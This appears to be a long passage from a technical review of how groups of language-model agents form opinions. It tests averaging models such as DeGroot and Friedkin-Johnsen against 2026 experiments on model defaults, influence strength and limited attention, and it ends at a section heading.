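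Choices in games are harder to interpret but may be more informative. An agent may cooperate because it cares about others or because it expects cooperation in return. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimated preferences together with habits such as short-sighted planning and repeating the last move. Its model had separate terms for an agent's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Preferences estimated from standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in three social dilemmas, but models fitted in one dilemma had some predictive power in the others. The agents' choices therefore seem to reflect something stable that the standard tests partly miss.

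If agents' scores average during a conversation, we can safely conclude only that the agents revise their answers to that question by averaging. Their conduct may not change in the same way. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions, the model's choices often matched the ranking less well than before. A direct test would have agents make real choices before and after the same conversation and compare the change in choices with the change in scores.

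### When one number is enough

A single number may still describe a single trade-off. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the ones they chose. It placed the options on one scale, where a larger gap between two options means a more predictable choice. Such a scale makes sense only if models rarely choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models did this less often, so a single number may suit current agents better than older ones.

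Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that a single scale predicted which outcomes a model would choose, but not how hard it would work for them. One scale per subject predicted 94.4% of choices it had not been fitted to, on average across seven models. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their writing won a competition. Outcomes that a model ranked highly led to better work than low-ranked ones only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Directly urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they were able to improve.

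For a contested trade-off, an experimenter can derive the number from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent can save a user time by disclosing some personal data. The experimenter offers savings of 5 minutes, 10 minutes and so on, and records the agent's threshold, the smallest saving for which it discloses the data. If one agent's threshold is 10 minutes and another's is 30, and both move to 20 after a conversation, they have averaged something that guides their conduct. The threshold applies only to that kind of data and that kind of benefit. An agent that requires a large time saving to disclose a home address might disclose medical records for a very small one.

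## Do groups of AI agents end up where averaging predicts?

The DeGroot model makes two predictions about a well-connected group that talks for long enough. The members' scores should converge, and the score they converge on should be a weighted average of their starting scores. Researchers have tested both predictions with AI agents, but only for stated opinions and for beliefs about which answer to a question is correct. None of the experiments below measured conduct.

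### Where averaging fits well

Averaging has fit most closely in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, in which five agents discussed a fictional question, "What kind of person is Noah?" All five ran on the same model but started with different stances, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They talked for 20 rounds, and a sentiment classifier scored their messages. The researchers then searched for the DeGroot weights that best reproduced the scores. The remaining errors summed to 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3, 0.107 for Qwen2.5, and 1.10 for Mistral Large, the worst of five models. If these are sums of squared errors, as the fitting method implies, a typical prediction missed by about 0.01 for DeepSeek and 0.11 for Mistral.

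These numbers make the model look somewhat better than it is. Its 20 free weights were fitted to only 95 scores, the same ones it then had to reproduce. Each round's prompt also told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average.

The even spread of starting stances can also make averaging indistinguishable from drift toward a model default. Imagine five agents that start at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and never read one another's messages. In every round, each drifts 10% of the way toward a model default of 50. Because the group's mean is also 50 and stays there, a DeGroot model in which each agent puts 0.92 of its weight on itself and 0.02 on each of the others would fit this group perfectly, even though no agent influenced another. A model has little reason to hold a strong view about a fictional person, but a habit of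 writing balanced descriptions of people would be enough to produce this pattern.

In a second set of discussions, the researchers kept each agent's first message in its context and fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model. On average, the agents put 82% to 98% of their weight on current scores, depending on the language model, so they held only weakly to their first message even when they could reread it. The researchers also mixed five language models in one group. In that group, DeepSeek V3's fitted weight on Qwen2.5 was 0.76 when the first messages were not kept in context and 0 when they were. Once a group's scores have nearly merged, many sets of weights make the same predictions, so a close fit is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

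*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which included predicting rounds not used for fitting. Groups of four to eight agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds, with one agent in each group defending a wrong answer. In every round, each agent reported a probability for each of the five options. A Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted to whole discussions accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities, across six language models and two sets of questions. When the model was fitted only up to round 7 and then run without further data, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. Refitting after each new round improved the forecasts slightly in every case, which suggests that the weights change a little during a discussion.

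The later rounds are easy to predict, though. These groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing changes after round 7 might do almost as well. The agent defending the wrong answer also had instructions to hardly ever change its probabilities, which makes them easy to fit.

The other agents' starting points matter more for interpreting the result. These agents answered each question alone before the discussion, and nobody had assigned them a view, so their initial belief was the model's default. In the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, a pull toward the initial belief would look the same here as a pull toward the default. An experimenter can tell them apart only by starting the agents with a belief that differs from the default.

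### The right speed but the wrong endpoint

Yazici and colleagues started agents in such places and wrote the weights into the prompts rather than fitting them. They told self-confident agents to give 80% of the weight to their own opinion and open-minded agents to give 60%, with the rest split equally among each agent's neighbours. Because the matrix W was known before each discussion began, the DeGroot model could already forecast the discussion's speed and endpoint. The 20 agents in each group ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and discussed one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds. A second language model rated each message, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

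The agents' scores converged. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the scores fell exponentially from near 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 315 discussions of all topics, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083. It was about twice as high, at 0.165, in another 108 discussions where the prompts still described agents as self-confident or open-minded but didn't give percentage weights. Agents with explicit weights in their prompts may therefore agree more than agents usually would.

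Across 110 discussions, the time that disagreement took to halve closely followed the formula ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|). Part of the variation in λ₂ came from prompting agents to be more or less stubborn, with self-weights between 65% and 90%. More stubborn agents would change more slowly under almost any theory. The faster convergence of groups with denser networks is stronger evidence that agents influenced each other. If each agent were drifting separately toward a default, having more neighbours should not speed it up.

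The DeGroot model predicted the agents' final scores poorly, with a root mean square error of 0.32 on a scale of length 1. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only "for" and "against", it was right 60% of the time.

Part of this failure comes from how the researchers set the starting stances. They drew each agent's stance at random, with for, neutral and against equally likely. The average of 20 such stances usually lies near the middle of the scale, so the forecast hardly changed from one discussion to the next, even though the actual endpoints differed. A further 150 discussions with lopsided starts are more informative. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, but groups that began mostly in favour could still end up against it. On veganism, groups drifted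 toward approval instead.

A pull toward a model default can leave the predicted speed almost right and the endpoint wrong, because it moves all the agents the same way. Suppose that each agent gives a share h of its weight to the model default d and averages as before with the rest:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − h)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + hd

Disagreement is now multiplied by about (1 − h)|λ₂| each round instead of |λ₂|, which is almost the same if h is small. But the centrality-weighted average of the scores, which stays fixed in the DeGroot model, moves a fraction h of the remaining distance toward d each round. After t rounds it has covered 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ of the original distance.

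With λ₂ = 0.8, disagreement halves every 2.7 rounds when h = 0.03 and every 3.1 rounds when h = 0. Few experiments could detect that difference, but after 80 rounds with h = 0.03, the group has moved 91% of the way from the DeGroot endpoint to the default.

### Putting the default into the equation

Probine and colleagues estimated the size of this pull. Their fullest equation gives each agent four inputs:

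xᵢ(t+1) = s·xᵢ(t) + q·(average of the neighbours' scores) + g·xᵢ(0) + h·d

The shares s, q, g and h add to 1. An optional parameter gives more weight to neighbours with similar scores. The researchers compared eight versions of this equation. Four had no default. These were the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, each with and without the extra weight on similar neighbours. Two added a default to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with and without the extra weight. The last two left out the neighbours, so each agent moved toward the default by itself, with or without an anchor to its initial score.

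Groups of 30 agents wrote social media posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents ran on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with four to eight billion parameters. For three of the nine combinations of model and topic, the table gives the error in the predicted group mean, summed over a run of about ten time steps. Scores range from −1 to 1. All the errors come from runs not used for fitting.

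| Version of the equation | Llama, vaccines | Qwen, climate | Gemma, gun control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 1.558 | 1.266 | 1.368 |
| DeGroot with like-minded weighting | 1.403 | 1.125 | 1.368 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | 1.560 | 1.266 | 1.370 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen with default | 0.194 | 0.559 | 1.033 |
| Default and anchor, no neighbours | 0.190 | 0.576 | 1.077 |

Adding the default cut the error by 88% for Llama on vaccines and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. The smallest gain was 14%, for Gemma on climate change, where the equation already did fairly well without a default. There, the default also increased the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of scores by 12%. Anchoring agents to their initial scores made almost no difference anywhere. Like-minded weighting reduced the error by up to 15% when the equation had no default, but by very little when it had one. Groups of 60 Llama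 agents showed the same pattern on vaccines.

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with averaging. Removing the neighbours from the equation never raised the error in the mean by more than about 4%, and lowered it in two of the nine combinations.

However, the group mean is a poor test of whether agents influence each other. When two agents move toward each other by the same amount, the mean doesn't change. So if all agents have about equal influence, a group that averages will have nearly the same mean as a group whose agents ignore each other. The spread of the scores should be a better test, because averaging narrows it. But the equation without neighbours predicted the variance at least as well as the equation with them in all nine combinations.

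The fitted shares support a similar conclusion. An agent's current score received 0.60 to 0.70 of the weight, though this depends mostly on how long a time step the researchers chose. The default received 0.17 to 0.37, the neighbours 0.004 to 0.17, and the initial score at most 0.04.

That last figure is surprising, because the agents' instructions repeated their assigned stance before every post and described it as their stable perspective, which should strengthen the anchor. Probine and colleagues note that these reminders may have affected the fitted shares. The reminders most likely made agents less receptive to their neighbours, so they can't easily explain why agents with a fixed stance in their prompt drifted so consistently toward another one.

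### Separating influence from bias in pairs

With only two agents, an experimenter can vary the distance between them while the default stays the same. Brockers and colleagues did this with six language models and 12 statements, running 25 debates for each combination of starting opinions. In a simplified form, their model of one agent's change in a round is

change in xᵢ = α(t)[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)] + β(t)[d − xᵢ(t)] + other biases

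The first term is the other agent's influence and the second is the pull of the default. There are two other biases. One is a tendency to agree with any statement, which the negated statements separate from the pull of the default. The other is a pull on the second speaker toward the first speaker's opening opinion. The researchers checked that the method could tell these effects apart by applying it to artificial data in which the strength of each effect was known, and it recovered those strengths.

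The pull of the default explained more of the changes than any other term in all six models, and influence came second in most. The fitted defaults were near the scientific consensus on questions such as climate change, and closer to neutral on questions of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi. These defaults roughly matched the models' answers when they had no assigned persona. Fine-tuning one model on opinionated messages moved its default toward the opinions in those messages.

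For GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models in the experiment, influence tended to be at least as strong as the default. But their agents changed their opinions less than the others did, and influence looked strong partly because the default's pull was weak. With Grok, the two agents ended about as far apart as they began.

All of these effects faded within a few rounds, which neither the DeGroot model nor a constant pull toward a default allows for. Fading affects where agents end up as well as how fast they move. Suppose the default draws an agent 30% of the way in the first round, and the pull then shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) each round. However long the conversation lasts, the agent will cover only about 42% of the distance, so it keeps part of its starting opinion even though the equation contains no anchor.

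### Does the starting opinion still matter at the end?

Yang proposes a test that doesn't require fitting a whole model. An experimenter runs the same discussion from several starting points and plots the group's final mean against its initial mean. If the agents only average, a group that starts 10 points higher should finish 10 points higher. If the model default determines the outcome, the starting point should make no difference.

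To see what lies between these extremes, give each agent a share a for the weighted average of current scores, g for its own initial score and h for the default d, where a + g + h = 1:

xᵢ(t+1) = a[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + g·xᵢ(0) + h·d

Now take the mean of this equation over all agents. Assume that the network is balanced, so that the weights each agent receives also add to 1. Averaging then leaves the mean unchanged, and if m(t) is the mean after t rounds,

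m(t+1) = a·m(t) + g·m(0) + h·d

Once the group has settled, m(t+1) and m(t) are the same number, m*. Moving a·m* to the left gives (1 − a)m* = g·m(0) + h·d. Because 1 − a is g + h, this becomes

m* = (1 − κ)m(0) + κd, where κ = h/(g + h)

The plot is therefore a straight line with slope 1 − κ. Yang calls the shift from the initial mean to the final mean the bias, which equals κ(d − m(0)). If a is 0.6, g is 0.3, h is 0.1 and the default is 90, then κ is 0.25. A group that starts at 20 ends at 37.5 and a group that starts at 60 ends at 67.5, so the 40-point difference between them shrinks to 30. The slope is needed as well as the bias because a group that starts at the default shows no bias even if the default completely determines its final mean.

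Yang ran this test on groups of frontier models from mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average bias for four of the six claims.

| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
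| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the debatable claims, the slopes were close to 1 and the biases close to 0, as averaging predicts. On the settled claims, groups running on Claude and GPT-5.5 moved toward the truth, nearly all the way on flat Earth but only a little over half the way on vaccines. For flat Earth, Claude's slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1. Claude rated the claim at about 2 when asked alone, and the groups started at 48 on average. The formula therefore predicts a bias of about −46, which is what Yang measured.

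The difference probably arises because training gives agents more to weigh against their neighbours' views on some topics than on others. Nearly all of a model's training data supports the same answer on the shape of the Earth, so a neighbour's rating gives it little reason to reconsider. On remote work, the training data supports conflicting views, and the agent relies mostly on the other agents' ratings. In the equation, h is large in the first case and close to zero in the second. Yang argues that a well-known 2023 result, in which Chuang and colleagues saw agents converge on the scientific view, mixes these two cases together.

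A default of 0 or 2 is at the end of the scale, where scores can move in only one direction, so Yang repeated the test with facts whose answers lie between the ends. One was the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water, which is 71. Groups running on Qwen reached that figure whether they started at 15 or 90. They did the same for the share of water in the human body and of oxygen in the air, with slopes within 0.01 of zero. Claude and GPT-5.5 had slopes of 0.10 or less on two of these facts but 0.72 on the body's water content.

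Gemini's slopes ranged from 0.89 to 1.01, so its groups ended close to wherever they started. A model can therefore have a clear default and still not return to it. Some models seem to treat an assigned view as a role to maintain, even when the view is false.

Yang's formula assumes that agents stay attached to their initial scores, but Yang also found that agents that change their views, such as those running on Claude and GPT-5.5, hold to their latest opinion instead. For these agents, g is close to zero and the formula gives κ = 1 for any h above zero, so every such group eventually ends at the default. The slope after t rounds is (1 − h)ᵗ, so it depends on when the experimenter stops. If h is 0.01, the slope is 0.95 after five rounds and 0.45 after 80. Yang's discussions lasted only a few rounds, so slopes near 1 show that the default's pull on debatable claims is weak, but not that it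 is absent.

Some groups also failed to converge when they argued in prose instead of exchanging numbers. In six-agent discussions on a fully connected network, groups running on Claude and GPT-5.5 converged to within about 5 points on average, while groups running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen stayed 59 to 76 points apart after four rounds. Yang also uses this contrast to test whether influences add up.

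### Why the studies disagree

The biggest difference between these experiments is where the agents started relative to the default. The honest agents in Abedini et al. began at the default, and the agents who discussed Noah probably had only a weak one. In both cases, a model with no separate term for the default could fit well. Yazici et al. and Probine et al. assigned many agents opinions other than the default, and the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models did badly.

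A DeGroot model with 20 free weights can fit a drift toward any point within the range of the agents' scores, by giving more weight to the agents nearest that point. Yazici and colleagues fixed their weights in advance, which prevented this. If they had fitted the weights to each discussion afterwards, they might well have reported a good fit and missed the default.

Held-out data solves this problem only if it comes from discussions with new starting opinions. Rounds 8 to 10 of a discussion share their starting opinions with rounds 0 to 7, so a model can predict the later rounds well and still be wrong about how final opinions depend on starting ones. Probine and colleagues tested on separate discussions with their own starting opinions, which is a harder test.

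Topic explains less than Yang's results suggest. Putting the shares fitted by Probine and colleagues into Yang's formula, with g as the share for the initial score and h as the share for the default, gives slopes between 0 and 0.12 for all nine combinations, if their networks are roughly balanced. Yet one of their topics, gun control, is as debatable as nuclear power, for which Yang found slopes near 1, though climate change and vaccines could count as settled facts. Results for Gemini models also differ between studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash drifted against Bitcoin in the experiments of Yazici and colleagues, while Gemini 3.5 Flash barely drifted on any topic in Yang's.

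Newer models may have weaker defaults, or follow their instructions more faithfully. The comparison by Brockers and colleagues points in this direction, and Probine and colleagues suggest something similar for Llama 3.1, the oldest of their three models and the least responsive to neighbours. But the format of the discussion differed too. An agent that sees its previous rating as a number can copy it or adjust it slightly, whereas one that writes a new post or argument has to formulate its position again each time, and its default can influence the result. Separating these explanations would require running the same models on the same topics in both formats, for the same number of rounds.

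The instructions in the prompts affect how closely the results match averaging. The Noah prompts asked for a combination of views and the prompts of Yazici and colleagues stated exact percentages, which both favour averaging. Probine and colleagues' prompts told agents that their view was stable, which works against it. An agent in ordinary use would rarely receive any of these instructions, so the fitted weights should be measured again before they are applied to a deployed system.

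### Is averaging with a default still averaging?

An update that includes a default is still a weighted average in the mathematical sense. The default is one more fixed input, so the new score is still a sum of existing numbers with non-negative weights that add to 1. The proofs about speed carry over with small changes.

But the added term reverses the model's prediction about groups. In the DeGroot model, the group ends up at a weighted average of its members' starting opinions, and the network determines the weights. If there is a default and no lasting anchor, the starting opinions have no effect on where the group ends up, and the network affects only how long it takes to get there. A designer who wants a group of agents to pool different values would succeed in the first case, but in the second the group would settle on the language model's own position after several rounds.

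The equation can also remain an average when agents have almost no influence on each other. For Llama agents discussing gun control, Probine and colleagues estimated a share of 0.29 for the default and 0.004 for the neighbours, so each agent averages almost entirely over its own last post and a constant. Calling this opinion formation in a group would be misleading. The term fits much better for the faster convergence of dense networks in the experiments of Yazici and colleagues, and for the slopes near 1 that Yang found on debatable claims.

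A fitted default can also explain too much, because if both d and h are free, the equation will fit any steady drift the agents share. That drift could come from the model's training, but it could also come from the wording of the prompts, the scoring method, or better arguments on one side of the question. To guard against this, researchers can measure the default separately, by asking the model for its view before any discussion, and put that number into the equation. Yang did this for flat Earth, and the prediction held. Brockers and colleagues found that their fitted defaults correlated with the models' unprompted answers but didn't always match them, so something besides the default was probably influencing their debates.

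Measuring the default first would also help with forecasting. For some models on settled facts, and for small models on many contested topics, a single agent's answer before the discussion probably predicts the group's final position better than any average of the opinions the agents were given.

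## Does influence grow with distance and add up across sources?

A group can look as if it averages even when its members barely influence one another, so it helps to test one agent at a time. An experimenter can set an agent's starting opinion, show it another view and record how far its opinion shifts. The DeGroot model assumes that this shift is proportional to the distance between the agent's opinion and the source's, and that the influences of several sources add up. Experiments of this kind can test each assumption separately.

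### How far agents move toward distant views

An agent that reads one source at distance d and gives it a fixed weight w moves by wd. Under bounded confidence, it moves by this amount only if d is within the bound. If the weight instead fades smoothly with distance, as w·exp(−γd), the shift is wd·exp(−γd), which rises until d = 1/γ and then declines. With γ = 2, the shift peaks at a distance of 0.5, and at a distance of 2 it is only about a fifth of its peak size.

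*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) measured how often agents changed their view after reading posts at different distances from it. Each agent played a social media user with one of 11 views on remote work, from −1 ("as strongly against as you can be") to 1. It read one post by another user and then chose its view again. The researchers tested every pair of views at five levels of stubbornness. Agents were most likely to change their view when the post was 0.4 to 0.6 away. At the maximum distance of 2, the probability of a change was 0.17 for DeepSeek, 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini.

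Averaging can explain the rise at short distances, because the agents had to choose from labels 0.2 apart. An agent that puts 20% of its weight on the post would shift by 0.04 at a distance of 0.2, which rounds to no change. But at a distance of 2 the same agent would move by two labels every time, so averaging with a fixed weight can't explain the decline. The changes at that distance also can't be large enough to make up for how rare they are. Even if GPT-4.1-mini adopted the opposite view whenever it changed, its average shift would be only 8% of the gap.

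The decline looks more like a weight that shrinks gradually than a sharp cutoff, since some agents still changed their view at the maximum distance. However, these figures pool the five levels of stubbornness, and the pooled curve would also fall gradually if each level had a sharp cutoff at a different distance.

The experiment's design may have produced some of the decline. Two agents can be 2 apart only if they are at opposite ends of the scale, so every agent tested at that distance held the most extreme view available. Such an agent may be harder to move at any distance, and it has no room to move further away. The prompt matters more, because in it the agents were told that a convincing post may persuade them, especially if it expresses a similar view, and that a strongly opposing post can provoke resistance. This closely resembles a description of bounded confidence, so the agents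 may have just followed it.

When agents exchange numbers, by contrast, the straight-line fits in Yang's four-axis test show that each extra point of distance added about the same amount to the shift for most models. Proportional influence is therefore a reasonable assumption for ratings, at least for those models, but a less safe one for prose.

The group fits by Probine and colleagues, in which extra weight on like-minded neighbours barely improved predictions, don't settle how influence changes with distance. Their equation fixes the total weight on all neighbours and then divides it, giving closer neighbours a larger share. If an agent's neighbours are all equally far away, the factor that reduces weight with distance cancels out, so distance makes no difference. Fitting the equation can therefore show whether agents favour near neighbours over far ones, but not whether influence weakens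 with distance in general. The neighbours also had so little total weight that how it was divided hardly mattered. When the researchers varied γ over its whole range for three combinations of model and topic, the error changed by at most about 1%. Brockers and colleagues assumed that influence is proportional to distance in their debates between pairs and left a confidence bound to future work, so their results don't test the assumption either.

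### When agents move away from a source

An agent that averages its view with that of a single source can't move away from that source. Yet in a study by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, agents that read a post from the opposite side of the debate moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that read a post from their own side that was more moderate than their own view became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases. The prompt listed both reactions as possibilities. In Yang's experiments, none of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour.

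Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each agent's chat history showed it stating a confidence between 5% and 95% in some claim. The agent then read another agent's confidence and stated its own again. Dhayalkar divided the agent's shift by its distance from the other agent to get a realised weight, which is negative when the agent moves away. Among pairs at least 30 points apart, 4.7% to 24.2% of the realised weights were negative, depending on the model. Dhayalkar concludes that no averaging model can represent these updates, and that bounded confidence can't fix this because it changes only which opinions an agent averages.

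This conclusion assumes that the agent's own view and the other agent's view are the only inputs. Suppose an agent at 50 reads a view of 80, and its model default is 10. If it puts 70% of its weight on its own view, 10% on the other view and 20% on the default, it ends at 0.7×50 + 0.1×80 + 0.2×10 = 45. It has moved away from the other agent's view even though every weight is positive.

Dhayalkar also ran the prompts without another agent's view, to see how each model drifted on its own. For Llama 3.1, 41.4% of updates landed outside the range between the two views, but only 3.7% did so against the direction of that drift. This second share was below 13% for seven of the eight models and 38% for the smallest, a version of Qwen2.5. Drift toward a default could therefore explain most, but not all, of the larger models' departures from averaging.

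### How strongly agents respond to one neighbour

Yang measures an agent's response by its coupling gain. The experimenter keeps the agent's own opinion fixed, varies the opinion one neighbour states, and fits a straight line to the agent's new opinions. The slope of that line is the gain. An agent with a gain of 0.25 ends 5 points higher when its neighbour's rating is 20 points higher. A gain of 0 means the agent ignores its neighbour, and a gain of 1 means it fully matches each change in its neighbour's opinion.

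The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude. These values are precise to about 0.01, and rewording the prompt didn't change them. But the gain may have little to do with social influence. When Yang replaced the neighbour with a number that had no source, DeepSeek's gain was 0.50, compared with 0.47 for a neighbour in the same test. Claude's was 0.09, compared with 0.11. A fitted influence weight may partly measure how strongly a model reacts to any number in its prompt.

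### Five neighbours compared with one

If influences add up, an agent that responds to one neighbour must also respond to a group of neighbours who agree with one another. Yang proves this for any additive rule, meaning one in which each neighbour's view exerts a pull, the agent adds up the pulls using non-negative weights, and a higher total always gives a higher new opinion. With the agent's own opinion held fixed, the argument runs as follows:

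1. One neighbour raises its rating from 40 to 60, and the agent's new opinion rises. The neighbour affects the agent only through the total, so the total must have risen. The neighbour's weight is therefore above zero, and a rating of 60 pulls the agent higher than a rating of 40.
2. Now five neighbours, including the first, all go from 40 to 60. The first adds as much to the total as before. The others can't cancel this, because their pulls change in the same direction and none of their weights is negative.
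3. The total rises again, so the agent's new opinion must rise too.

In the DeGroot model, five equally weighted neighbours move the agent five times as far as one if each keeps its weight, and exactly as far as one if the agent divides a fixed total weight among them. The proof doesn't require influence to be proportional to distance, so it also applies to bounded confidence, as long as the group states the same views as the single neighbour did.

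Agents that read numbers behaved roughly as an additive rule predicts. With five neighbours instead of one, Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67. Under averaging, if the agent's own view has a weight of 1, Claude's gain of 0.15 from one neighbour means that the neighbour has a weight of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Five neighbours then have a combined weight of 0.88 out of a total of 1.88, which predicts a gain of 0.47. The same calculation predicts 0.52 for GPT-5.5.

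When the group wrote prose, the order of the models nearly reversed:

| Model | Response to one neighbour's number | Response to a group's prose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | about 0.01 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.01 or less |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.01 or less |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Claude | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The second column uses prose instead of numbers and several neighbours instead of one, so it is fairer to compare results where both conditions use prose. In that comparison, DeepSeek's response fell from 0.27 for one neighbour to about 0.01 for a group, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.35 to 0.21. Ordinary averaging predicts no fall in either case. A more general additive rule could allow a fall if each additional pull had less effect than the last, but the added effect would have to shrink very sharply to fit DeepSeek's results.

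Across 15 models, those that responded more to one neighbour's number tended to respond less to a group's prose (rank correlation −0.48). The correlation stayed negative whichever model Yang left out. Yang argues that an additive rule cannot produce a negative correlation between the two. However, Yang calls the evidence suggestive, because a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the two measures were unrelated (p = 0.07).

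The correlation would be weak evidence even with more models, because it mixes numbers with prose. The argument that additivity rules out this correlation also assumes that a group multiplies every model's response by about the same factor. For example, a model with a gain of 0.15 that gives each of five neighbours its full weight has a response of 0.75 to the group. A model with a gain of 0.40 that divides that weight among the five still has a response of 0.40. Both follow additive rules, yet the model that responds less to one neighbour responds more to the group. DeepSeek's near-zero response is stronger evidence against additivity than the correlation is.

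Yang suggests that an agent's response may depend on whether its neighbours agree. An agent could follow a single neighbour but ignore several who disagree with each other. Whatever the explanation, a response measured with one neighbour poorly predicts how a group conversing in prose will behave. When used to predict which of Yang's six-agent groups would converge, it ranked them in the wrong order.

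### Limited attention

An agent may also ignore most of a group because its attention is limited. In the model of Liu and colleagues, each source gets a score, which is the reader's exposure to it multiplied by its prominence in the network. The reader raises every score to the power 1/β and divides by the sum, so that the resulting weights add to 1. The number β is the attention width. For three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights are:

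| Attention width | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow) | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 (wide) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Narrow attention can make a group behave like a much smaller one. If the group's final estimate gives weights q₁, …, qₙ to its members' starting estimates, its effective size is 1/(q₁² + … + qₙ²). Twelve equal weights give an effective size of 12, and two weights of 1/2 give 2. Liu and colleagues prove that if one source dominates everyone else's attention, sufficiently narrow attention keeps the long-run effective size at 8 or below, however many agents there are. In their calculations for 12 agents on networks with prominent hubs, widening attention raised the effective size from 3.0 to 9.8. When every agent had equally many links, the effective size was 12 at any width.

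Eight language model agents then received different clues to a problem, while the most prominent agent insisted on a wrong answer. The group was right 8% of the time with narrow attention and 73% of the time with wide attention. Without the stubborn agent, the figures were 58% and 72%. In a debate where influence was spread across the network and agents kept their own answers, widening attention raised accuracy only from 30% to 37%.

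The researchers also tested a remedy that lowers a source's weight as more agents attend to it. With narrow attention, this raised the eight-agent group's accuracy from 8% to 67%. The gain was smaller, from 0% to 24%, in a game of Werewolf where 16 agents had to identify a hidden liar who was also the most prominent speaker.

But in these experiments, the software that writes the prompts sets the attention width, so it is not a measured trait of the language model. The software adds messages in order of weight until it has covered 90% of the total weight, and withholds the rest. With narrow attention, an agent may receive only the wrong answer. The results show what happens when agents can read only a few messages, but not whether a model that receives many would concentrate on a few. The filtering also helps explain why influence-weighted averages predicted the groups' estimates so much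 better than plain averages, which give equal weight to agents whose messages few others received.

A direct test would be to show an agent every message and change one at a time. Even without that test, limited attention can't explain DeepSeek's result, because an agent that attends to only one of five agreeing neighbours should respond as it would to that neighbour alone.

### Which repairs are still averaging?

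Some changes to the DeGroot model alter only the weights, while others give up a central part of it:

| Change to the model | What it can explain | Is it still averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights drop to zero beyond a bound | Agents ignore distant views | Yes |
| Weights fade with distance | The shift peaks and then declines | Yes |
| Weights concentrate on prominent sources | Most neighbours have little effect | Yes |
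| Weights depend on whether neighbours agree | An agent follows one neighbour but not a group | Only in a loose sense, because influences no longer add up |
| Some weights are negative | Agents move away from a source even without a default | No |

The first three keep every new opinion within the range of the agent's inputs, although weights that depend on distance can let small errors grow.

If the weights can depend on anything, no update that falls between the lowest and highest values being averaged could refute the model. For example, if an agent at 20 hears from one at 80 and moves to 35, weights of 0.75 on its own value and 0.25 on the other agent's fit the change, whatever caused it. To test the model, an experimenter has to choose the rule for the weights before seeing the result. One way might be to estimate the rule from pairs of agents, then use it to predict how an agent responds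 to five sources at once. Yang's results suggest that such predictions would be roughly right for numbers but often wrong for prose.

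## Do agents adopt another view whole instead of moving part of the way?

Under discrete adoption, an agent either keeps its view or adopts another one whole, whereas averaging can move it part of the way. Discrete adoption may suit language models well, because many questions they are asked have answers such as "yes", "option B" or "refuse", with nothing in between.

### Copying, majorities and thresholds

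Under the voter rule, an agent picks a neighbour at random and copies its opinion. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) describes the usual version, with two opinions, 0 and 1, on a fixed network. Under the majority rule, the agent takes the opinion that most of its neighbours hold. Under a threshold rule, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied in the 1970s, the agent switches once a set share of its neighbours hold the other opinion. The rules give an agent at 0 very different chances of switching to 1:

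| Share of neighbours at 1 | Voter | Majority | Threshold of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

### Why copying can pass for averaging

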